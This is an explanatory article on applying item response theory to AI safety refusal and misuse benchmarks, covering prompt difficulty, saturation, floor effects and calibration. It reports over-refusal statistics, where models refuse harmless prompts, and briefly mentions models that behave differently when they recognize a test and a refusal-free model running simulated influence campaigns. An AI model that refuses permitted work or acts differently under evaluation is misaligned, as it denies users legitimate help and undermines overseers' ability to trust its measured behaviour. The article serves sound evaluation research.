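# Choosing prompts near the refusal threshold to make AI safety tests more discriminating

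## What a refusal test measures and why some prompts tell you more than others

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and outside evaluators test the safety of these models by sending them a list of prompts and counting the acceptable responses. A refusal test checks whether a model turns down the requests it should and answers the others. A misuse test checks how much a model could help someone with harmful aims. The results, usually reported as one percentage per model, are used in release decisions, purchasing guidelines and public leaderboards.

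That percentage gives every prompt the same weight, although some prompts distinguish between models far better than others. A prompt that every model handles well, or that every model fails, has no effect on their ranking. Designers of school and aptitude tests had the same problem with exam questions long ago, and they developed a set of statistical methods for it called item response theory. Frederic M. Lord's *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems* (1980) is a standard reference for the theory. D. J. Weiss and G. G. Kingsbury's 1984 article is a standard reference for computerized adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on the answers so far. AI researchers have adopted both methods, with models as the test-takers and prompts as the questions.

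### Prompts, judges, and what a 1 means

Most refusal tests use both violative prompts, which are requests the model should not fulfil, and benign prompts, which are harmless requests, often on a sensitive topic, that it should answer. Refusing a benign prompt is called an over-refusal. Anthropic describes a typical test in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model. The baseline set has 6,000 handwritten prompts on topics from the company's usage policy. Anthropic reports the share of harmless responses to violative prompts and the share of benign prompts refused.

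A refusal test needs both violative and benign prompts, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the violative prompts while failing all the benign ones. Anthropic's figures show a milder version of this trade-off. Claude Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.69% of violative prompts, compared with 97.95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it also refused 0.83% of benign prompts, compared with 0.09% for Sonnet 4.5.

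Misuse tests come in two main forms. In the first, testers try to get around a model's refusals of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced a harmful response. HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests from 2024, is a common starting point. The second form tests for dangerous knowledge directly, without measuring refusals. WMDP-Bio, for example, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to bioweapons, and a correct answer counts against the model.

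Something has to turn each response into a score. That is the job of the judge, which may be a person, a simple program that searches for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model with written instructions. The convention throughout is that 1 stands for the response the test rewards and 0 for anything else. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, follow it across eight public test sets, and Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, across six, including WMDP-Bio. The behavior behind a 1 differs a good deal from one set to the next:

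| Test set | What the prompts are | Response that earns a 1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | harmful requests | declining | phrase matching |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | declining | language model |
| Do-Not-Answer | harmful requests | declining | trained classifier |
| OR-Bench-Hard | harmless requests that look harmful | answering | language model |
| WMDP-Bio | questions on hazardous biology | a wrong answer | answer key |

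Attack success rate runs the other way: if every attempt counts once, it is simply the share of zeros.

An "item" here is a prompt together with its scoring rule, because the rule can change the result as much as the wording does. Suppose a model resists a certain attack 95% of the time. With one attempt per prompt, it scores 1 with probability 0.95. If the tester instead makes ten independent attempts and gives a 0 when any of them succeeds, the probability of a 1 falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the same prompt becomes a much harder item.

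The judge's strictness works in the same way. HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, has two language models grade each response on a five-point scale. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed its data in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, scoring a response 1 only if both judges gave it full marks and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule as the conservative option and say that it discards the differences between lower grades. They also warn that a 0 records the judges' opinion, which may be wrong.

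The score also isn't perfectly repeatable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same prompts to the same model services more than once. For the median service, the verdict differed between runs on 2.8% of items when a classifier judged the responses, and on 25% when the judge measured similarity to reference answers. So it makes sense to speak of a model's *chance* of responding safely to an item, even when the tester collects only one response.

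Developers often put separate filters around a model. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) that its classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses. A refusal rate measured through such a product therefore measures the model and the filters together.

### The two-parameter model

Item response theory places models and items on one common scale. A model's position is its ability, θ (theta). The word comes from school testing and misleads a little here, since θ stands for a tendency to respond as the test rewards and has nothing to do with intelligence. On WMDP-Bio, ignorance raises it. An item's position is its difficulty, b, the ability at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. Each item also has a discrimination, a, which describes how sharply the chance of a safe response climbs as ability passes that point. The chance depends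 on how far the model's ability lies above the item's difficulty, multiplied by the discrimination:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is the two-parameter logistic model, with parameters a and b. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. By convention, zero on the scale is near the average model and one unit is about one standard deviation, so most models fall between −2 and 2.

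Item A, an invented example, is an openly harmful request with low difficulty and weak discrimination (b = −1, a = 0.8). Item B, also invented, is a request whose harmful purpose is clear only from context, with higher difficulty and strong discrimination (b = 1, a = 2).

| Model's ability θ | Chance of a safe response, item A | Chance of a safe response, item B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
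| 0 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The chance of a safe response to item A rises slowly across the whole ability range. For item B, the chance is low at low abilities and rises quickly around ability 1, from 0.12 at ability 0 to 0.88 at ability 2. A safe response to item B is therefore decent evidence that a model is in the upper part of the range, while a safe response to item A rules out very little.

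There are simpler and richer versions of the model. The Rasch model gives all items the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a floor, so that even a very weak test-taker succeeds now and then; Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, give the example of blind guessing on a four-option question, which comes off about a quarter of the time. (WMDP-Bio turns this upside down. A model that knows no biology still hits the right option sometimes, so its chance of a "safe" wrong answer stops short of 1, and the two-parameter curve has no place for that.)

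Researchers have not fully settled which version suits safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted every version to responses from up to 192 models. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every test set, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected the equal-discrimination assumption on all eight. But the Rasch model scored better on seven of the eight under a stricter criterion that penalizes extra parameters, a result they attributed to the size of the penalty. Stewart and colleagues, working with 81 models on HarmBench, found that the Rasch model predicted unseen responses better than the two-parameter model when both used a single ability scale. Most likely, items do differ in discrimination, but a hundred or so models are barely enough to estimate by how much.

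In their basic form, all these versions assume that one trait drives the responses. That assumption may not hold for HarmBench, where Stewart and colleagues got clearly better predictions by using a separate ability for each of direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Reproducing a copyrighted text depends largely on whether the model memorized it, which is different from declining to help with a crime.

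### How much one response is worth

If a model has a 99% chance of handling a prompt safely and then does so, the tester has learned almost nothing. The two-parameter model puts a number on this. Write p for the chance of a safe response and x for what actually happened, 1 or 0. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a supposed ability accounts for the response, is

ℓ(θ) = x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)

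The logistic curve has the slope dp/dθ = a p(1 − p). Differentiate ℓ using that slope and nearly everything cancels, leaving

dℓ/dθ = a(x − p)

This is the pull that one response exerts on the ability estimate: the gap between outcome and expectation, times the discrimination. A safe response at p = 0.99 pulls with a force of only 0.01a. An unsafe one would pull with 0.99a, but it happens once in a hundred tries. Over many tries the pulls average out to zero, and their average square is a² times the variance of x. A yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p), so

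I(θ) = a² p(1 − p)

Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information; for a single prompt it is the item information. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, trace it to the same variance and point out that it peaks at p = 0.5 and vanishes toward either extreme. As long as responses are independent once ability is given, information simply adds up over prompts, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. For a = 1:

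| Chance of a safe response | Item information | Prompts needed to match one at even odds | Standard error after 100 such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | about 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 25 | 1.01 |

The values for 0.1 and 0.01 are the same as for 0.9 and 0.99, since a prompt that a model nearly always fails is as predictable as one it nearly always passes. The standard error of 1 in the last row is about as wide as the whole spread of abilities among the models, so a hundred prompts that a model passes 99% of the time can hardly show where it falls within that spread.

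The information in a single response is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the response, [a p(1 − p)]² / p(1 − p), which simplifies to a² p(1 − p). Information therefore rises with the variance, p(1 − p), because the squared slope grows faster than the variance as p approaches even odds. Near that point, a small difference in ability changes the chance of a safe response enough to more than make up for the extra noise.

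A prompt's information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, a, so doubling a quadruples the information at any given p. A prompt with a = 2 and p = 0.9 provides 0.36, more than the 0.25 from a prompt with a = 1 and p = 0.5. With a tenfold spread in discrimination, such as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, the most discriminating prompts provide a hundred times as much information as the least discriminating ones at the same p.

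A sharper item gives more information at any given p, but its p also moves away from even odds faster as ability moves away from the item's difficulty. For a model two units above the difficulty, an item with a = 1 gives p = 0.88 and information of 0.105, while an item with a = 2 gives p = 0.98 and information of only 0.071. Highly discriminating prompts therefore give a lot of information only over a narrow range of ability. The same is true of the invented items. For a model at θ = 1, item B gives 1.00 and item A gives 0.09, but for a model at θ = −1, the blunter item A gives more (0.16 against 0.07).

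The formula also shows that selecting prompts with a success rate near 50% doesn't guarantee that they are informative. If a prompt is so ambiguous that every model, cautious or careless, refuses it at random half the time, then p = 0.5 for every model, and the prompt has zero discrimination and therefore zero information.

### Two things that people call a threshold

A model's response threshold is the region where it is about equally likely to respond safely or unsafely. It lies where item difficulty matches the model's ability, so each model has its own threshold, which testers find by measurement. A cut score is the ability or score that separates pass from fail in a decision, such as whether a model may go on sale. People choose it by weighing how bad each kind of mistake would be. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make this point about the cutoff in their audit for models that behave differently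 when they recognize a test. They set the cutoff to flag 10% of genuine models, and describe the 10% as a policy choice that no data could have supplied.

For example, suppose a company will release a model only if it responds safely to 99% of some reference prompts, all with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. Solving the equation for p = 0.99 gives a cut score of θ = ln 99, or about 4.6. For a model right at the cut, a hundred reference prompts estimate θ with a standard error of about 1. A hundred prompts with difficulty 4.6 and the same discrimination would reduce it to 0.2, because a model at the cut has an even chance of responding safely to each one.

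Such a model gets about 50 of those harder prompts right, so the pass mark must drop from 99 to 50. A company that switched to the harder prompts but kept the old 99% rule would raise its cut score from 4.6 to 9.2, probably without meaning to.

When a model's ability is close to the cut score, prompts with difficulties near that score can be used both to estimate its ability and to decide whether it passes. A model far from the cut needs different prompts for each purpose. For example, a model at θ = 1 would respond safely to about 3% of prompts with difficulty 4.6. A couple of dozen of these prompts would be plenty to show that it falls short, but they would give a very imprecise estimate of its ability, which its developer needs in order to compare this month's version with last month's. Prompts for that comparison should have difficulties around 1.

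### Difficulty is a relation between a prompt and a group of models

Testers estimate a prompt's difficulty from the responses of particular models, and the estimate is meaningful only in relation to those models. Spagliardi and colleagues state that their item parameters are specific to the models they evaluated and are not intrinsic properties of the items. Similarly, Stewart and colleagues note that prompt sets nearly all of their 81 models pass may still measure weaker models well.

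Models differ in *which* prompts are difficult for them, so correcting for a shift in the zero of the scale between groups isn't enough. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate this. Besides its baseline benign prompts, the company generated a set meant to be harder by adding elaborate justifications and academic framing to harmless questions.

| Over-refusal rate | Baseline benign prompts | Benign prompts meant to be harder |
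|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 6.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.04% |

Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on the new prompts than on the originals, apparently because it treated a long preamble as a sign of false pretenses. Opus 4.6 did better on the new prompts, probably in part because they were only in English and left out a category on explosives that it was especially cautious about. Even so, the order of the models reversed, by margins far outside the error bars.

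A single scale cannot reproduce such a reversal, whatever difficulties the items are given. In the two-parameter model with positive discriminations, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item, so if Sonnet 4.5 is ahead on one set of benign prompts, it should be ahead on all of them. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes one remedy, which gives each model and each item a location in a shared space, in addition to the usual ability and easiness. The chance of success rises as the distance between the two shrinks, so two models of equal overall ability can do well on different prompts. Anyone choosing prompts near the response threshold therefore has to say which models the prompts are for.

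## Recognizing floor and ceiling effects in safety tests

Once testers have chosen which models to compare, they can check whether an existing prompt set still distinguishes them. In a ceiling effect, nearly every model earns a 1 on nearly every item, so the scores bunch near the best possible value. AI researchers usually call such a test saturated. In a floor effect, the scores bunch near the worst possible value. Both effects hide real differences between the models, because a response that testers could have predicted gives them almost no information.

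### Signs of a ceiling

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HELM Safety scores for six 2025 models: GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides HarmBench, the leaderboard includes SimpleSafetyTests (blunt requests about severe harms), Anthropic Red Team (prompts people wrote to provoke a model) and XSTest (harmless prompts that sound dangerous, mixed with unsafe lookalikes). The last two columns below are calculated from the scores and the number of prompts.

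| Test set | Prompts | Scores, best to worst | Gap, first to fifth | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.98, 0.92, 0.66, 0.65, 0.47, 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.026 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| XSTest | 450 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.017 |

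Outside HarmBench, 17 of the 18 scores are bunched at 0.95 or higher. An average over several sets can hide this. About four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5's leaderboard average (0.98) and Grok-4's (0.84) comes from HarmBench alone, although the averages make it look like a broad difference in safety.

A tester who has the individual responses can also count the items on which every model got the same score. The totals alone allow a rough estimate. On SimpleSafetyTests, six models lost about 14 points out of 600. If the judges gave every response either full marks or none, at most 14 of the 100 prompts drew an unsafe response from any model, and at least 86 did not help rank the models. Before selecting a subset, Spagliardi and colleagues remove any item whose variance across models is 0.01 or less. Since they have at most 82 models per set, one model with a different score is enough to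 keep an item. The count depends on which models are in the group, so it should include only the models being compared. Adding a few weak models will create variation on prompts that don't help rank the strong ones.

Bunched scores can still be informative if the test is large enough to detect small differences between them, so testers have to compare those differences with the margins of error. Researchers often skip this step. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

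Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the comparison into an index. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]

The saturation index, exp(−R²), is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error and near 0 when the gap is large. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 count as high, and values above 0.9 count as very high. Of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation.

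Akhtar and colleagues set m, the effective number of prompts, to the square root of the actual number, so the 1,000 prompts on Anthropic Red Team count as about 32. The gap between first and fifth place is more than six standard errors by the ordinary calculation in the table, but only about one with this adjustment. They chose the square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating their results, which is reasonable but has little to do with sampling theory. When they used the actual number instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ordering barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is probably best for sorting test sets by how saturated they are. The ordinary standard error is the better starting point for deciding whether two particular models differ, with some extra allowance for mistakes by the judge.

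By the ordinary calculation, SimpleSafetyTests is the only set in the table that fails to separate its first and fifth models, with a gap of 1.8 standard errors against the usual requirement of 1.96. But Stanford AIMS's catalog entry *HarmBench* lists that test set as saturated too, even though its scores run from 0.40 to 0.98, and the lab also lists Anthropic Red Team, XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated. The reason is probably that many models score near the top of HarmBench. Spagliardi and colleagues count 19 of their 77 models between 0.95 and 1.00. HarmBench can still separate Grok-4 from GPT-5, but it may be of very little use for finding the safest of those 19.

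### Anthropic's attempt to write harder prompts

Anthropic's refusal test had a ceiling effect. On the baseline violative prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses 99.64% of the time (±0.05 percentage points) and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 99.69% of the time (±0.04), so the gap was about the size of the error on either score. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic called these prompt sets saturated and described an experiment with harder ones.

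The company generated 5,000 violative and 5,000 benign synthetic prompts in each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in all, compared with 6,000 handwritten prompts in the baseline. It also varied their style, making violative requests less explicit about their purpose. One benign prompt, a plain question about how researchers measure unconscious bias, became the same question from a psychology student working on a thesis.

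Both new sets were also in English only and had no prompts on high-yield explosives. Anthropic published results for each of the baseline's seven languages, so it is possible to take out the language difference by comparing English with English:

| Model | Harmless responses to violative prompts: baseline | Harder set | Benign prompts refused: baseline | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
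| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

The harder violative prompts were barely harder than the baseline prompts. Haiku 4.5's score fell the most, by less than half a percentage point. In English, Opus 4.6 scored 99.11% on the baseline prompts and 99.18% on the harder ones. Its score appears to drop if the baseline includes every language (99.64%), but the change of language accounts for the whole drop.

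On the large new set, Opus 4.5's lead of 0.10 percentage points over Opus 4.6 was statistically significant. Anthropic attributed this largely to the number of samples, and a closer reading of the responses showed no meaningful difference in safety. The lead amounts to about 70 responses in 70,000. If all the prompts have equal discrimination, 70,000 prompts with an average success rate of 99.18% provide no more information than about 2,300 prompts with a 50% success rate. Adding prompts to a saturated set shrinks the error bars very inefficiently, and it can make a difference statistically significant even when it is too small to matter in practice.

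Rewriting the benign prompts changed refusal rates a great deal, and the reversal between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remains when both sets are in English. The lack of explosives prompts may have helped Opus 4.6, but leaving out a topic can hardly explain a two-hundredfold rise for Sonnet 4.5. A single model's settings also mattered. Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.69% of the harder benign prompts in its default mode and 5.32% in a mode that lets it reason for longer first.

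Anthropic's staff know their models well, and they still guessed wrong about the violative prompts. An author's belief that a prompt is hard is a hypothesis, and the test of it is to run the prompt on the models in question. A pilot would have been enough here. With 300 prompts of each kind, Sonnet 4.5 would have refused about 25 of the benign ones, while Opus 4.6 would have failed two or three of the violative ones. (OpenAI reduces the guesswork for its Production Benchmarks by building them around requests that its existing models handled badly, which brings a bias of its own.)

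The harder benign set now separates all four models by differences far larger than the margins of error, but Opus 4.6 already gets almost the best possible score. Anthropic could therefore use the set to show that a successor is worse, but hardly that it is better.

### Fitted abilities near the ceiling

Item response theory may seem to distinguish models near the ceiling without new prompts. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied have safety scores above 0.95, but their fitted abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. In the researchers' example, models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of ability. Spagliardi and colleagues present this as extra resolution among the safest models.

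A good part of the spread comes from the scale. Ability is measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which grow without limit as p approaches 1. The log-odds of 0.957 and 0.999 are 3.1 and 6.9, so the two raw scores are already 3.8 units apart on this scale before anyone fits a model. On 1,000 prompts, those scores mean 43 unsafe responses and 1, a difference far beyond chance. The fitted abilities also rank the models almost exactly as the raw scores do, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every set. The fit therefore mostly stretches differences already visible in the raw scores.

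The harder matter is how precise the stretched-out values are. Close to the ceiling, p(1 − p) is nearly equal to 1 − p. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the total information is then roughly the number of unsafe responses that the tester should expect. Spagliardi and colleagues use the standard error

SE = 1 / √(1 + total information)

The extra 1 comes from the paper's prior, an assumption about abilities made before looking at any model's responses. A model with 43 expected unsafe responses has a standard error of about 0.15. With 4 expected, the error is about 0.45, and with 1 it is about 0.71, not much better than the 1.00 that the prior would give with no responses. The real discriminations vary, and the paper doesn't report standard errors for these abilities, so these figures are only a rough guide. Judging by them, the two ends of the range probably do differ, and the order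 of the few models at the very top is probably mostly noise.

Verdicts that flip between repeated runs can also obscure small differences near the ceiling. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a flip rate of 2.8% for the median service with a classifier as judge. Nearly certain items should flip less often, but even a tenth of that rate would change about three verdicts in 1,000, and scores of 0.998 and 0.999 differ by only one in 1,000.

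The distances between fitted abilities are also hard to interpret. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts about 12% of models above 1.19, but on Anthropic Red Team 87% of them are above it. One unit therefore no longer corresponds to about one standard deviation among models, and a gap of five units can't be read as five standard deviations. It would be safer to use the fitted abilities to sort the models into a few broad groups, and then compare the models in the top group on harder prompts. AIR-Bench 2024, a set of adversarial prompts across 314 risk categories, is one candidate, since none of the models that Spagliardi and colleagues tested on it scored above 0.95.

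### Floor effects

A floor effect appears when the attack is so strong, or the models so weak, that almost nothing scores a 1. All defenses then look equally bad, and on a chart of attack success rates, every bar is near 100%.

The tester's scoring rule can produce a floor. Suppose one defended model resists each independent attack attempt 80% of the time, another resists 90% of the time, and a prompt scores 0 if any attempt succeeds. With enough attempts per prompt, both models will score close to 0.

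| Attempts per prompt | Chance of a 1, weaker defense | Chance of a 1, stronger defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |

With 50 attempts on each of 400 prompts, the stronger defense would hold on about two prompts and the weaker one on none. Testers could conclude that a determined attacker would get through either defense, but not that the stronger one fails half as often per attempt. Five attempts per prompt would bring both models' odds of holding close to even and separate the models better than one attempt does. Because more attempts make the test harder to pass, a tester who finds a floor effect can reduce the number of attempts before discarding any prompts.

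Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for when top models are statistically alike without being near the ceiling. The cause may be a limit that all current models share or a noisy or insensitive test, and later models may score measurably differently. Their index is high whether or not scores are near the ceiling, because it uses only the gap between top models and the error in that gap, so a tester also has to look at the level of the scores. If ten defenses all hold on about 2% of prompts, none of them works against this attack, and ranking them would be meaningless.

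Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, by having a version without refusal training run simulated influence campaigns. A high score on this test counts against the model, and the score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But the test appeared to be saturated, and its targets were simulated people, so Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive.

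### What saturated sets are still good for

Anthropic kept its saturated prompts because, according to the Opus 4.6 system card, they still help to identify clear regressions, where a new model does worse than an earlier one, in time to correct them during training. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, for example, staff noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless prompts, traced the problem to prompts containing images, and reduced it.

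A saturated set of easy prompts can reveal a large decline in a model's safety but can barely detect improvement. For example, if a model passes 100 prompts with a discrimination of 1 at a rate of 99%, about one response is unsafe. If the model's ability falls by three units, its chance of a safe response drops to 83%, and the tester sees about 17 unsafe responses. If its ability rises by three units instead, the expected number of unsafe responses falls from 1 to 0.05, which is too small a change to notice.

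Claude Fable 5.1 shows such a decline. Anthropic reports separate results for the model with no system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds to every conversation) and for the model on its consumer site, claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Benign prompts refused, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% |
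| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse on harmful requests than any of the other models. Most of its gap to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Many of those responses discouraged drug use, but Anthropic deliberately grades this set conservatively to reveal more kinds of failure. Strict grading like this can also move scores away from the ceiling.

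The drop nearly disappears on claude.ai, where Fable 5.1 is back at 99.53% and Opus 5 has the lowest score. Whether the set looks saturated therefore depends on both the model and the product around it. Without a system prompt, the refusal rate on the benign set is already 0%, so no later model can improve on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9.

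Anthropic updates its prompts and grading between releases and warns that results for older models shift when it does, so Fable 5.1's 94.67% shouldn't be read as a five-point fall from the 99.64% that Opus 4.6 scored in February. Checking for a regression requires running both models on the same version of the test, with the same judge and system prompt.

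## Estimating how hard each prompt is

Anthropic's staff guessed wrong about which rewritten prompts would be harder for their own models, so testers need to measure difficulty. They can send each prompt to one model many times, fit an item response model to many models' responses, or train a program to predict difficulty from a prompt's wording.

| Method | Data needed | What it estimates | Best use |
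|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 10 to 100 responses per prompt from one model | That model's chance of a safe response | Comparing attacks on one model, or defenses for it |
| Group calibration | Responses to every prompt from dozens of models, preferably hundreds | Difficulty and discrimination on a common scale | A test that many models will take |
| Prediction from text | A calibrated set of similar prompts | A rough difficulty for prompts nobody has run | Sorting a large pool of new candidates |

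### Sampling one model repeatedly

If a model responds safely k times in n independent tries at the same prompt, the estimated chance of a safe response is k/n. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true chance.

| True chance of a safe response | Standard error, 10 samples | Standard error, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

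If a model responds safely to a prompt half the time, 10 samples will usually include between two and eight safe responses. Ten safe responses out of 10 is also weak evidence, since the true chance of a safe response could be as low as 0.74 (the 95% lower bound). With 100 safe responses out of 100, that bound rises to 0.97.

These errors matter most when prompts near the threshold are rare. Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time to 900 prompts in a pool and 50% of the time to the other 100. A tester samples 10 responses to each prompt and keeps every prompt with three to seven safe responses. This keeps about 89 of the 100 prompts at the threshold and about 63 of the easy ones, so about four in ten of the selected prompts are easy. Sampling another 100 responses to each of the 152 selected prompts would identify almost all of the easy ones. Both stages take about 25,000 responses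 in total, compared with 100,000 for sampling the whole pool 100 times. The tester should calculate the final rates from only the new samples, because the first ten helped determine which prompts were selected.

Collecting only one response per prompt can hide most of the structure in the data. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) simulated models that differed in only one trait. The strongest single dimension explained 24% of the variation in responses with one response per prompt, 73% with ten and more than 85% with thirty. They chose ten for their own study to balance accuracy against cost.

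Repeated samples are useful only if the tester runs the model the way its users do, including at the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, a model mostly repeats itself, so ten samples provide little more information than one. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their models at four combinations of temperature and a related setting. Each model's attack success rate varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across them. Agreement between settings on individual prompts was much weaker, with a kappa between 0.48 and 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They also cite *The Instability of Safety* (2025) for the finding that 18% to 28% of prompts get a different decision when the temperature or random seed changes. A model's total score can therefore stay nearly the same even when the prompts it fails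 change.

Sampling one model cannot separate a prompt's difficulty from its discrimination. In the two-parameter model, ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b), where p is the success rate, a is the prompt's discrimination, θ is the model's ability, and b is the prompt's difficulty. A success rate of 0.88 equally fits both a prompt with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty two units below the model's ability, and a prompt with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty one unit below. With only one model, the tester also cannot spot a prompt that every model refuses at random half the time. Running a second model that is clearly safer or less safe exposes many of these prompts, because both models get about the same success rate on them.

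### Fitting item parameters to a group of models

Group calibration starts with a table of 1s and 0s that has a row for each model and a column for each prompt. The usual program begins with a rough guess at each prompt's curve. It calculates which abilities would make each model's responses likely, adjusts the curves to fit those abilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. Adding one unit to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the program needs the convention that puts zero near the average model.

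Many developers publish only overall percentages, which can't be used to estimate how hard each prompt is. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rigorous science of AI evaluation requires item-level data.

Two 2026 studies provide most of the evidence on calibrated safety tests:

| | Spagliardi and colleagues (June) | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | 6 | 8 |
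| Models | 29 to 82 per set | up to 192 |
| Items | 100 to 11,435 per set | 5,255 in all |
| Source of responses | HELM Safety for four sets, new runs for two | new runs for all eight |
| Fitting method | variational inference, with priors | marginal maximum likelihood, with priors |
| Models held out to check the results | 10, over 70–100 random splits | a quarter, over 20 random splits |

Spagliardi and colleagues took model responses to AIR-Bench 2024, Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests from the HELM Safety leaderboard, which covers 77 to 82 models. For WMDP-Bio and SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice test, they ran 29 models in a day for about $100. They used only English prompts and scored a response as 1 only if it was in the judge's highest safety category.

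Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model and item, at temperature zero. Besides AdvBench, HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and OR-Bench-Hard, they used SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests), AHB (harmful requests disguised with literary styles), Health-ORSC (health questions whose harm depends on context) and TruthfulQA (questions that test for common misconceptions). After they removed items without a valid score and items on which all models agreed, 5,067 items remained. Of the 192 models, 169 had responses for all eight sets.

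Both teams fitted each test set separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results support this choice, since a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in abilities across their sets, and models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. The two studies share only HarmBench, and their difficulty estimates for it aren't interchangeable because the models and the judging differ. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that difficulties from one evaluation setup may not carry over to another.

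Testers can also combine group calibration with repeated sampling. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fits a Rasch-type model to the number of successes in several tries at each item. It also describes two simple checks on the responses. The model inversion rate is the share of comparisons in which the stronger of two models does worse than the weaker one on the same item. The item inversion rate is the share of comparisons in which a model does worse on the easier of two items. Both should be 0.3 or lower. A rate near 0.5 would suggest that a single scale of ability and difficulty explains almost nothing about the responses.

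### Why a small group of models gives unstable estimates

Psychologists who calibrate tests for people often have thousands of test-takers. According to *Item Response Scaling Laws*, a sample of 100 is typically too small, yet few AI studies have many more than that. Adding prompts doesn't help much, because each prompt's two parameters have to be estimated from the responses to that prompt alone. SafetyBench has 11,435 prompts but only 29 responses to each.

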